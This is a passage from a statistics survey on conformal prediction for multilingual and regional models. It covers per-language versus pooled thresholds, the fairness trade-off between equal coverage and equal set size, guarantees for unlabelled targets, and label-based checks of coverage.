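Separate thresholds do not always help the languages with the least data. Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik studied a model that marks the names of people, places and organisations in sentences (*Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*, 2026). Each prediction set contained complete labellings of a sentence, so a set of three gave three ways to mark the names in that sentence. They tested the model on Wikipedia sentences in nine European languages, with a coverage target of 95%.

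| Language | Coverage, pooled threshold | Coverage, separate thresholds | Labellings per set, pooled threshold | Labellings per set, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 92.3% | 96.1% | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| English | 93.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Polish | 95.0% | 96.1% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Portuguese | 96.4% | 96.3% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| French | 96.6% | 96.7% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Italian | 96.8% | 96.5% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
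| German | 98.5% | 96.8% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Dutch | 98.9% | 96.5% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 99.2% | 96.3% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

English had the second-lowest coverage with the pooled threshold, so a team that checked only smaller languages would have missed the problem. In Russian, a separate threshold raised coverage by less than four points but made the prediction sets more than three times as large. When a model ranks the true answer far down its list, each extra point of coverage requires many more candidates.

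Coverage with separate thresholds was slightly above 95% everywhere, probably because Singer and colleagues also included the first labelling whose score reached the threshold. Their sets therefore usually contain one more candidate than the standard method's.

### Estimating the quality of translations

Zerva and Martins (2023) show in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* that the choice of nonconformity score affects which languages lose coverage. They built 90% intervals for a model that predicts how highly a person would rate a translation, using 16 language pairs and five estimates of the model's uncertainty. Their score divided the model's error by its estimated uncertainty.

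With a pooled threshold and uncertainty estimated by quantile regression, coverage was lowest for Tamil to English (79.3%) and highest for English to Japanese (99.0%). It was below 90% for all nine pairs with English as the target language. When uncertainty was instead estimated by training the model to predict the variance of its own errors, coverage ranged only from 86.2% to 94.3%, and the order of some pairs reversed. Coverage for English to German fell from 97.3% to 86.3%, while coverage for Kannada to English rose from 88.1% to 94.3%.

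Separate thresholds brought coverage to between 87.7% and 91.7% for every pair and all five estimates. The choice of estimate still matters, because a score that adapts better to each language needs less correction from the threshold.

### Medical questions in Arabic and English

Calibrating each language separately can give correct coverage even when the model's answers are little better than guesses. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* tested Qwen, whose results are described earlier, and Jais, a model its developers adapted for Arabic. The study also reports how often the sets were useful. The table uses the 90% target and probabilities rescaled to correct overconfidence.

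| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Jais answered only 31% of the Arabic questions correctly, compared with 24% for guessing. Its sets still had 90% coverage, but two thirds of them listed every option. Coverage alone would not have shown any difference between the models.

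Yao and colleagues' separate thresholds for Swahili and Javanese likewise gave valid coverage but few useful sets.

### Equal coverage or equal set size?

Researchers disagree about whether equal coverage is fair when it gives some groups much larger sets. Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage as a fairness standard in 2020, and many others adopted it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, argue for equal set sizes instead. They reason that people benefit mainly from small prediction sets. If separate thresholds enlarge the sets for a group where the model is weak and shrink them where it is strong, people will get the most help with the group that was already easier.

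In an experiment, 600 participants each answered 50 questions. In one task, they saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose that person's occupation. In the others, they chose an occupation from a written biography or an emotion from a voice recording. Some participants had no help. Others saw prediction sets made with either a pooled threshold or a separate threshold for each age group or gender.

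Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the sets improved each group's odds of a correct answer, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally. The table shows how the results changed from pooled to separate thresholds.

| Task | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
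| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 labels | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 labels | 1.01 → 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal across groups but the benefits less equal. For photographs of older people, the estimated odds of a correct answer were 8% higher with sets from a pooled threshold than without help, but 9% lower with sets from separate thresholds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ratio used to compare benefits between groups cannot be below 1, so chance differences tend to push it up. The consistent direction across tasks is more convincing than any single figure.

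One result does not fit the argument for equal set sizes. Cresswell and colleagues also tried a method that fixes the average set size instead of guaranteeing coverage. For the biographies, the average set sizes for women and men differed by only 0.01 labels, but the benefits were still unequal, with a ratio of 1.34, about the same as with separate thresholds.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, extended the comparison by having language models make the decisions instead of people. On the same three tasks, separate thresholds again gave less equal benefits than a pooled one, although the size of the effect often differed greatly from that in the human experiment. Across four data sets and five conformal methods, smaller gaps in set size were associated with more equal benefits, but smaller gaps in coverage with less equal benefits.

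Liu and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for each cluster of similar labels instead of for each group of people. All groups then share the same thresholds, and set sizes tend to differ less between groups. A multilingual system calibrated this way would lose the coverage guarantee for each language.

The case for equal coverage is strongest when a system acts without human review. In the African study, the pooled threshold gave Somali readers about six times as many wrong automatic labels as the Somali threshold did. They would have had faster service under the pooled threshold, but many of the automatic labels would have been wrong.

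Sets of equal size can also hide a weak model. With a pooled threshold, the entity-recognition sets averaged 1.8 or 1.9 labellings in every language, but their error rate was nearly ten times as high in Russian as in Spanish. Šuppa and Kopčan's XNLI sets hid a loss of coverage in the same way. Equal coverage brings larger sets, but they at least show users where the model is unsure.

Comparing average set sizes can also be misleading when groups contain different mixtures of cases. Suppose that in each of two languages, sets contain on average 1.2 labels for news and 2.4 for tweets. If news makes up 80% of the texts in the first language and 20% in the second, the overall averages are 1.44 and 2.16. Making these averages equal would give the second language smaller sets and lower coverage than the first for the same kind of text.

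Gao and colleagues found many such cases when predicting people's occupations from 2018 US census data. They compared women's and men's set sizes at several education levels and coverage targets. In 69 comparisons, the gap at one education level clearly contradicted the overall gap. After they reweighted the data to make the two groups comparable, none of these clear contradictions remained.

Neither standard removes the difference in the model's accuracy between groups. In *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (2026), the same researchers prove that a pooled threshold unavoidably distorts coverage when the groups' scores have different quantiles. Separate thresholds remove the distortion but usually make set sizes less equal. A team that wants similar coverage and similar set sizes across groups needs a model that works about equally well in every group, which may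 require more training data or, for some languages, translation.

### Dialects and districts inside a group

A separate threshold for Arabic guarantees average coverage over Arabic texts, but not coverage in each dialect. Some dialects can still be poorly covered, just as some languages can be under a pooled threshold. The same is true of districts within a country that has its own threshold.

Gao and colleagues measured such hidden differences in a data set of biographies, from which a model predicts each person's occupation. They used separate thresholds for women and men, with a 90% coverage target for both. Within individual occupations, coverage still differed between women and men by up to 16.1 percentage points.

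To reduce these gaps, in each occupation they raised the nonconformity scores of whichever gender had higher coverage and lowered those of the other. They chose the adjustments on separate data, then recalibrated the thresholds for women and men. The adjusted score is still a fixed function, so the rank argument and the guarantee for each gender still apply. The largest gap fell to 9.0 points, and average set size hardly changed. On a data set where the largest gap was 1.0 point, the adjustment increased it to 1.3.

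This approach needs fewer calibration labels than a threshold for every combination of gender and occupation, but coverage for each gender is an average over occupations. If that average stays the same, coverage can rise in one occupation only if it falls in another. The same would be true of dialects within a language.

Dividing the groups further quickly leaves too few labels in each. After Singer and colleagues adjusted for language and sentence length, coverage for the "miscellaneous" class of names was still only 93.0%, against a target of 95%. They considered dividing the sentences again by the number of names in each, but the groups would have been too small to calibrate reliably.

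The system also has to know which group a new input belongs to. Language identification programs are less reliable for languages with little data, and a Somali article mistaken for Swahili would get the Swahili threshold. One solution is to group the calibration examples by the program's output instead of their true language. The guarantee then holds for texts the program identifies as Somali, but not for Somali texts it misidentifies.

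Some groups depend on the value to be predicted, as when translations are grouped by their human rating. Zerva and Martins found that their intervals contained the human rating for fewer than half of the worst translations. They tried a separate threshold for each quality level, but the human rating of a new translation is unknown, so they had to choose the threshold from the model's prediction. Coverage for the worst translations improved but remained far below 90%.

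## What can be guaranteed where there are no local labels?

Guaranteeing useful coverage in a language or region without labels requires an assumption about how it relates to those with labels. Reweighting assumes covariate shift. Other methods assume that the target is a mixture of known groups, lies within a stated distance of the source, or is a random draw from the same population of groups.

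### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose a team has labelled tweets in English and a million unlabelled tweets in Oromo, and each tweet is positive, negative or neutral. Imagine three worlds that differ only in the true labels of the Oromo tweets. In the second world, every tweet that was positive in the first is negative, every negative one is neutral and every neutral one is positive. The third world applies the same change to the labels in the second.

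The team's data are identical in all three versions, so any method returns the same prediction sets in each. For every Oromo tweet, each of the three labels is correct in exactly one version, so the coverage rates in the three versions add up to the average number of labels per set. If coverage is at least 90% in each version, the sets contain at least 2.7 of the three labels on average, which is no better than a model that has learned nothing could do. With the 62 land-use labels of FMoW, the same argument gives an average of at least 55.8 labels per set.

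More unlabelled tweets would not help. The argument is stronger than the earlier impossibility theorem, which concerned coverage at each individual input, because it shows that even average coverage over a whole language cannot be guaranteed. *Multi-source conformal prediction* points out that this is true even with a single source. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, explain the difficulty by splitting a shift into a change in the inputs and a change in the answers to them. Unlabelled target inputs reveal only the first.

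Rotated labels are an extreme case, but milder versions occur. In the hate-speech study, no one could have worked out the fifth country's verdicts from the posts and the other four countries' verdicts.

### When the target is a mixture of known groups

Suppose a service receives messages in several languages and has labelled examples in each, but doesn't know the language of a new message or how common each language will be. The Mondrian method requires the language of each new message, but Yang and Jin developed a method that can be used without it.

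For a new input x and a candidate answer y, the method computes a conformal p-value in each group k:

p_k(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores in group k that are at least as high as the score of y)/(n_k + 1).

A small p-value means that the answer y would fit the model's prediction unusually badly for a case from that group. Keeping every answer with a p-value above α gives exactly the group's ordinary conformal set. The method keeps an answer if its largest p-value across the groups is above α.

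For example, suppose there are 99 calibration tweets in Hausa and 99 in Igbo, and the candidate answer is "positive". If four Hausa scores and 19 Igbo scores are at least as high as the candidate's, its p-value is 5/100 in Hausa and 20/100 in Igbo. With α = 0.1, the answer stays in the set because the larger p-value, 0.20, is above 0.1, even though the Hausa set would exclude it.

The largest p-value is above α whenever at least one group's p-value is, so the prediction set is the union of the groups' own sets. If the new case comes from group k, the union contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, because group k's own set does. If the target is a mixture of the groups, its coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each group, so it is also at least 1 − α, whatever the proportions are and even if they are unknown.

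The guarantee can make prediction sets larger than necessary. If all groups share one model and one score, the union is the set given by the highest of the groups' thresholds. In the forest example, every prediction would use the hard forest's threshold, which is higher than the easy forest needs. When there are many groups, chance raises the highest threshold further. With 100 calibration examples in each of 16 equally difficult languages, the highest of the 16 thresholds would give about 95% coverage on average, although every language needs only 90%.

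The sets also grow when the same input tends to have different labels in different groups. If a satellite reading usually means maize in one country and soybean in another, a set that is valid in both must often contain both crops.

### A score that makes the combined sets smaller

Yang and Jin reduced this cost by choosing the nonconformity score for the combined set instead of for each group separately. They first worked out the smallest possible set in the ideal case where the probability f_k(y|x) of each answer is known for every group. At input x, this set contains the answers for which

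λ₁(x)f₁(y|x) + … + λ_K(x)f_K(y|x) > 1.

The weights λ_k(x) are zero or positive. A group has a positive weight only if its coverage exactly equals the required level.

To see why this helps, suppose two groups have the following probabilities for four possible answers, the coverage target is 60%, and both weights are 2.

| Answer | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
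| A | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.8 |

Taking the most probable answers first gives {A, B} for group 1 and {C, D} for group 2, so their union contains all four answers. Using the weighted sum gives {B, C}, which has exactly 60% coverage in both groups with half as many answers.

In practice, the method estimates the probabilities and weights from training data and uses the negative of the weighted sum as the nonconformity score. It then calibrates in each group and takes the union as before. Because the score is fixed before calibration, bad estimates can make the sets larger but can't break the guarantee.

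Yang and Jin tested this on three simulated groups, with 2,000 examples in each and a 90% target. Where the labels depended linearly on the inputs, the prediction sets were 34% smaller on average than plain unions. In the corresponding regression test, they were about 22% narrower. In both, coverage in the worst group was close to 90%. The classification sets were almost as small as those built from the true probabilities, but the regression sets were somewhat larger than that ideal because the full distribution of a continuous answer is harder to estimate.

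The method also kept coverage close to 90% in the worst region on FMoW and in both urban and rural areas on PovertyMap, where sets built from a single group had fallen well short. On FMoW, its sets were smaller than some of the sets built from a single region.

All of this requires labels from every group in the mixture. A stream of Hausa messages and English messages is a mixture of the two languages, but messages that switch between them mid-sentence are not. Oromo is not a mixture of the languages in the African tweet data either, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The pooled threshold gave about 80% coverage in the two unseen languages. The highest threshold among the known languages would be safer, but nobody could tell beforehand whether it was high enough.

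### When the target lies within a stated distance of the source

A second approach is to assume a limit on how much the distribution of scores can change, then choose a threshold that works for every target within that limit. This is called distributionally robust conformal prediction.

The calculation is simplest for total variation distance. If the two score distributions are a distance d apart, coverage can fall by at most d, so calibrating at 90% plus d guarantees 90% coverage. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the same correction.

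If the distance is at most 0.05, one calibrates at 95%, which needs at least 19 calibration examples. If it is at most 0.09, one calibrates at 99%. At 0.10 the required source coverage reaches 100%, and only sets that contain every possible answer are guaranteed to give the intended coverage, because a tenth or more of the target's scores could be higher than any in the source, and no finite threshold is sure to include them.

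*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a family of distances called f-divergences, which average a function f of the likelihood ratio between the target and source scores. It shows that the worst case for any threshold reduces to a problem with only two outcomes, a score below the threshold or above it. In that worst case, as much probability as the limit on the divergence allows moves from below the threshold to above it. The answer is again an ordinary threshold at a raised level, which a computer can find quickly.

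For the chi-squared divergence, defined as half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1, a threshold with source coverage β has a worst-case target coverage of

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

where ρ is the largest divergence allowed. To guarantee 90%, one calibrates at about 93.5% for ρ = 0.01, 97.3% for ρ = 0.1 and 99.5% for ρ = 1. The required level never reaches 100%, so with enough calibration data the threshold is always finite. This is possible because the divergence is infinite if the target contains scores that never occur in the source, which rules out the case that made total variation fail.

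The choice of distance can matter as much as its size. In the forest example, where the errors are 50% more spread out in the target, the results would be:

| Distance | Value in the example | Source coverage needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.19 | over 100% | infinite |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.22 | 99.55% | 2.84 m |
| Chi-squared | infinite | – | infinite |

This target needs a threshold of 2.47 metres. The Kullback–Leibler version would give 94% coverage with intervals 15% wider than necessary, and the other two would give no useful interval. The chi-squared divergence is infinite because very large errors are so much more common in the hard forest.

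If the true distance exceeds the assumed one, coverage falls gradually. With total variation, for example, allowing for a distance of 0.05 when the true distance is 0.08 still gives at least 87% coverage.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, used in the earlier test at new camera locations, allows every score to rise by a fixed amount and a small share of scores to change arbitrarily. This may describe a new sensor better than a limit on the likelihood ratio does, but the user has to choose both the amount and the share.

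### Separating the two parts of a shift

A single limit on the whole shift can make prediction sets larger than necessary, because part of the shift can be estimated from the unlabelled inputs. Ai and Ren reweight the calibration data for the change in inputs and apply the worst-case correction only to the change in how answers depend on inputs. Their method reduces to ordinary weighted conformal prediction if only the inputs change, and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues if only that dependence changes.

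In a simulation with 50 input variables, Ai and Ren changed the noise so that errors above 1.86 standard deviations rose from about 6% of cases to 10%. This change has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01, and correcting for it raises the level for a 90% target to 93.7%. They also shifted the inputs. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both had less than 90% coverage. The method with a single limit for the whole shift often returned infinitely wide intervals, because its limit had to include the change in inputs. Ai and Ren's method had almost exactly 90% coverage when given the correct limit of 0.01.

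Like other forms of reweighting, the method suits two regions with overlapping inputs better than two languages.

### Who knows the distance?

In that simulation, the researchers knew the distance because they had created the shift. Cauchois and colleagues describe choosing the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question about their method. They suggest estimating the level from variation within the source, since future data may differ from the source about as much as parts of the source differ from the whole. They look for large subsets of the calibration inputs where coverage is poor, then choose a limit that would give those subsets adequate coverage.

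They tested this on new versions of standard image benchmarks, which other researchers had collected by following the original instructions as closely as possible. Even so, ordinary prediction sets had only 88% coverage on the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage with every way of estimating the limit and were not much larger.

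These shifts were small compared with a change of language. Variation among English reviews may show that sarcastic or very long ones are hard for the model, but it gives no information about how well the model handles Yoruba.

Ai and Ren suggest using a few labelled target examples to estimate an upper limit on the distance. Without any, they suggest computing the sets for a range of limits and letting the user weigh robustness against set size. This shows how a conclusion depends on the unknown distance. For example, an analyst could report that a district's whole wealth interval stays below the poverty line for any distance up to 0.04. A reader who thinks a larger shift is plausible would then know not to rely on the classification.

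Results from languages with labels suggest that realistic distances are often too large for the total variation method. On XNLI, using the English threshold reduced coverage by 15–25 points for most of Šuppa and Kopčan's models in the languages with little web text. The total variation distance is at least as large as any such gap, so guaranteeing 90% coverage with this method would have required including every answer in each set. On MASSIVE, the gaps were 4–14 points, so a useful guarantee may be possible with some models, although the distance could be larger than the gap.

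Translating the inputs into English may reduce the distance, but measuring the reduction requires labels too. For a new language, a team could use the largest distance it has measured for other languages. This assumes that the new language resembles the others, and there is a more direct way to use that assumption.

### When the target is drawn like the known groups

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, treat groups, such as patients or regions, as random draws from a population of groups, with examples then drawn within each group. The groups may differ in any way, including in how answers depend on inputs, as long as the new group comes from the same population as the known ones.

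Their simplest method draws one example at random from each calibration group and discards the rest. These examples are exchangeable with one example from a new group, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. But K calibration groups yield only K scores, no matter how many labels each group has.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the examples. They give each calibration group a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its examples, and place the remaining 1/(K + 1) at infinity to represent the new group. The threshold is the score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α.

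The proof resembles the one for weighted conformal prediction. Given the examples from all K + 1 groups, but not which group is new, each group has probability 1/(K + 1) of being the new one, and each example in the new group is equally likely to be the one to predict. The threshold therefore gives at least 1 − α coverage on average over new groups. If no scores tie, this coverage is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

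The threshold is finite only if the weight at infinity is at most α. For a 90% target, this requires at least nine calibration groups, not counting any used to train the model. With eight, the new group would have a one-in-nine chance of being the hardest, which is more than the allowed 10%. Labelling more examples from the same eight groups would not change that.

With nine groups, the bare minimum, the calibration weights add up to exactly 90%, so the threshold is the highest score across all nine. With 19 groups, the threshold is roughly the 94.7th percentile of the scores, counting every group equally, and with 99 groups it is the 90.9th.

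Lee and colleagues compared their method with those of Dunn and colleagues in a simulation with a target coverage of 80%. One of the Dunn methods, pooling, averages the groups' score distributions without adding weight at infinity. Another, double conformal, calibrates within each group and then across groups, allowing half of the total error rate at each stage.

| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups | Interval width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups | Interval width |
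|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| Pooling | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.7 | 96.3% | 6.3 |
| One example per group | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |

The method that uses one example per group looks good in these averages, but its results varied more between trials because it discards most of the data. With 50 groups, all the methods except double conformal were close to the target.

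### Coverage in most new groups

Coverage can meet its target on average over new groups and still be much too low in some of them. In the earlier example of regional effects, the threshold of 2.326 gives 90% coverage on average over new regions, but coverage is 98% in a region with an effect of 0, 91% with an effect of 1 and 63% with an effect of 2.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, offer a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the sets contain the true answer for at least a share 1 − α of the cases in the new group. Their method computes a threshold in each calibration group, then takes the conformal quantile of these thresholds at level 1 − δ, as if they were scores. In the regional example, requiring 90% coverage in 90% of new regions would raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 2.93. This guarantee also needs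 at least nine calibration groups when δ is 0.1, because the chance that the new group's threshold is the highest must be at most 10%.

With too few groups, prediction intervals can be too wide to be useful, even when each group has many labelled readings. Duchi and colleagues predicted dopamine concentrations from the electrical currents measured by 15 electrodes, which differ in how they were built and tested. They trained and calibrated on about 20,000 labelled readings from each of five electrodes. For δ below about a third, the intervals covered the entire possible range from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar.

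With few groups, refitting the model with each group left out in turn gave shorter intervals than the simpler split method, because it can use nearly all the data for both training and calibration. The split method did better on camera-trap photographs, where 50 of 219 cameras were available for training and calibration.

Even with enough groups, one unusually difficult group can determine the threshold for all of them. To reduce this problem, Duchi and colleagues use a few labelled examples from the new group to estimate how large its scores tend to be. They make the same estimate for each calibration group from a sample of the same size, divide that group's threshold by it, and take the quantile of the results. They then multiply this quantile by the new group's estimate to get the final threshold, so an easy new group gets small prediction sets. The guarantee still holds because every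 group goes through the same procedure, but the method needs local labels.

### Are labelled languages and countries a random sample?

The assumption is reasonable when someone has chosen the groups at random, as Singh and colleagues did with countries for their map of African tree height. A survey team could do the same by picking 30 of a country's districts at random.

The languages in benchmarks were not chosen at random. They tend to have more speakers, more text on the web and more researchers who speak them, all of which probably make a model more accurate. In Šuppa and Kopčan's XNLI tests, someone who treated the languages with much web text as a random sample would have been too optimistic about Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. Those four have far more labelled data than most of the world's languages, so the overestimate could be larger for other languages.

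A similar problem arises with countries. War, poverty and remoteness can keep surveyors out of a country, and they also affect what its houses and fields look like from above. Countries without surveys can therefore differ systematically from those with surveys.

The number of labelled groups can also be misleading. If six of nine calibration languages are closely related, the set provides less information about an unrelated language than nine distantly related languages would. The guarantee is easier to defend for a narrower population, such as the dialects of one language or the districts of one country, but that population must then include at least nine labelled groups.

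### Auditing a model with target labels

A team that won't make any of these assumptions needs labels from the target. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a small number of them. The source and target can differ in any way, but the labelled target examples must be exchangeable with the new cases, as in ordinary calibration.

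The method keeps the old model unchanged and splits the target labels into two parts. The first part trains a simpler model, called the audit model, to predict whether the old model's top answer is correct. Its inputs can include the old model's confidence and how unusual the case is. The audit model's output then corrects the old model's probabilities, and the second part calibrates prediction sets based on the corrected probabilities.

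Suppose the old model gives a tissue image a 99% probability of containing a tumour, but the audit model estimates that the old model is right only 60% of the time on images like this one. The corrected probabilities are 60% for a tumour and 40% for no tumour, so the prediction set is more likely to include both answers.

Calibrating the old model directly on the target labels would give the same guarantee of average coverage. The audit model is meant to improve coverage where the old model is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 200 to 5,000 target labels, and on tissue images with 200 to 2,000. In the tissue test, 90% of the target images came from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another hospital. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary calibration fell well short of that where the old model was unreliable. The audited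 sets covered these cases much better and stayed about as small on average. Retraining the old model on the target labels also gave valid coverage, but its sets were unnecessarily large.

The main limitation is that a good audit model is hard to train from very few labels, and splitting the labels makes this harder. If a team with 200 labels used half to train the audit model, only 100 would be left for calibration. An audit also can't supply knowledge that the old model lacks. If the old model never learned a language, the audit would probably rate nearly every answer in that language as unreliable, and the prediction sets would have to stay large.

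## How can coverage in one language or region be checked?

To check coverage in one language or region, a team can label a random sample of the cases it receives from there and count how many prediction sets contain the true answer. A few dozen labels can show that a threshold has failed badly, but finding a shortfall of five percentage points takes hundreds. Tests on unlabelled inputs take less work but cannot certify coverage.

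The sample has to be random. If the only labels come from requests that the system passed to a person, the sample leaves out every request the system answered itself, and coverage on those may be quite different.

### How many labels a check needs

If the threshold is fixed and the test cases are independent, the number of prediction sets that contain the true answer follows a binomial distribution. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) turns this count into a pass/fail test. The result is a fail if a count as low as the one observed would be very unlikely with a true coverage of 90%.

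With 70 labeled examples and 90% coverage, the expected number of misses is seven. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects 90% coverage if there are 12 or more misses. The test would detect undercoverage about 77% of the time if true coverage were 80%, but only about 36% of the time if it were 85%.

By the normal approximation, the number of labels needed to detect a true coverage of c with 80% probability is

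m = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(c(1 − c)))/(0.9 − c)]².

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%.

| True coverage | Labels needed for one language | Labels needed per language when testing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 160 |
| 85% | 250 | 600 |
| 88% | 1,470 | 3,600 |

The last column corrects for multiple comparisons. If all 50 languages had exactly 90% coverage, 50 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm with probability 92%. The Bonferroni correction tests each language at 5%/50, or 0.1%, which replaces 1.645 with 3.09 in the formula. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if results are correlated across languages. The correction raises the number of labels needed to detect 80% coverage from 3,500 to 8,000 in total.

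Holm's method gives the same protection and detects slightly more shortfalls. It tests the language with the strongest evidence of one at 5%/50, the next at 5%/49, and so on, stopping at the first language that passes.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of good coverage if there are few labels. To show that coverage is above 85%, a team has to reject the hypothesis that it is 85% or lower, which takes about 280 labels if the true coverage is 90%. With a very large sample, the ordinary test would reject a threshold with 89.5% coverage, even though the shortfall hardly matters in practice. Valentin therefore recommends stating a tolerance beforehand. If anything down to 88% is acceptable, detecting a true coverage of 80% takes about 120 labels instead of 70.

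### Many random splits or one threshold

Researchers often split their labelled data at random a hundred times or more, recalibrate each time and report the average coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this to check that the software works correctly, but the average does not measure the coverage of the particular threshold that a team uses.

When a language has its own threshold and no scores tie, its average coverage over all possible splits is exactly k/(n + 1). Random splitting guarantees this for any data, even if every label comes from the wrong country or year. The average is more informative for a pooled threshold, because it then depends on how the language's scores compare with those of the other languages.

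To check the threshold in use, a team has to keep it fixed and count misses on labels not used to choose it. The check can fail even when the data have not shifted. If a team calibrates on 99 local examples and tests on 70 more from the same population, the test above would raise an alarm about 9% of the time instead of 4.5%, because some calibration sets give a threshold that is too low. Recalibrating on more examples from the same population would solve that problem, but it would not help if the population had changed.

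### Translations and neighbouring pixels

The binomial calculation assumes independent test cases, but translations of one item are not independent, since a difficult item tends to be difficult in every language. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's accuracy. Treating the translations of each problem as one cluster gave 1.62 points, so the 2,500 answers gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

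Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' values, also describes:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of answers per cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number. Miller's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28.

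The correction matters when averaging coverage over several languages. It isn't needed within one language, because each item appears only once. Using the same items in two languages helps when comparing their coverage. With a correlation of 0.28 and similar variances, the measured difference has 28% less variance than it would with separate items.

Correlation between neighbouring pixels reduces the effective sample size much more. Young (2026) proved in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* that an image of n by n pixels, whose correlation extends over r pixels, contains roughly n²/r² independent samples. In one Landsat image of Iowa, 145,684 test pixels were equivalent to about 1,930 independent ones, so a confidence interval for accuracy that treated them all as independent would be almost nine times too narrow. In an image of Chesapeake Bay, where the correlation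 extended over about 3 km, 112,497 pixels were equivalent to only 171. If misses are correlated over similar distances, 171 samples are enough to detect coverage as low as 80%, but not 85%.

Young recommends estimating the correlation range separately for each type of land. In an example with 40% cropland, 40% forest and 20% urban land, using one average range overstated the effective sample size by a factor of about 1.4.

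### Comparing scores

Several tests check whether the target data resemble the calibration data, instead of measuring coverage directly. The simplest test ranks each target score among the calibration scores, which requires some target labels. If the scores are exchangeable, they tend to spread evenly over the ranks. Scores from Sen and Saha's distant clusters were concentrated at the lowest and highest ranks.

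The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two distributions, so it covers all thresholds in a single test. Valentin prefers it to separate tests at many coverage levels, because correcting for so many tests makes each one less sensitive. But for a team that uses only one threshold, counting misses is usually better. With 70 target labels and a very large calibration set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference at the 5% level only when the gap is about 16 percentage points or more, while counting misses requires a measured coverage shortfall of about seven points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also detect a difference among low scores that has no effect on coverage.

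### Betting against exchangeability

When labelled cases arrive one at a time, a team can use a conformal test martingale, a running bet that the data are not exchangeable. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. For each new case, compute a conformal p-value by ranking its score among all the scores so far, with ties broken at random. As before, an unusually high score gives a small p-value.
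3. Multiply the capital by 1 + ε(p − 1/2), where the bettor chooses ε between −1 and 1 before seeing p.

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. An alarm set to go off when the capital reaches 100 then has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, however long the monitoring continues. By contrast, a team that repeats an ordinary 5% test every week will eventually get a false alarm.

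This simple bet detects only changes in the average p-value. If a region has more very easy cases and more very hard ones, the average can stay at 0.5 while coverage falls. Hallberg Szabadváry's version also includes bets on the spread and shape of the p-values.

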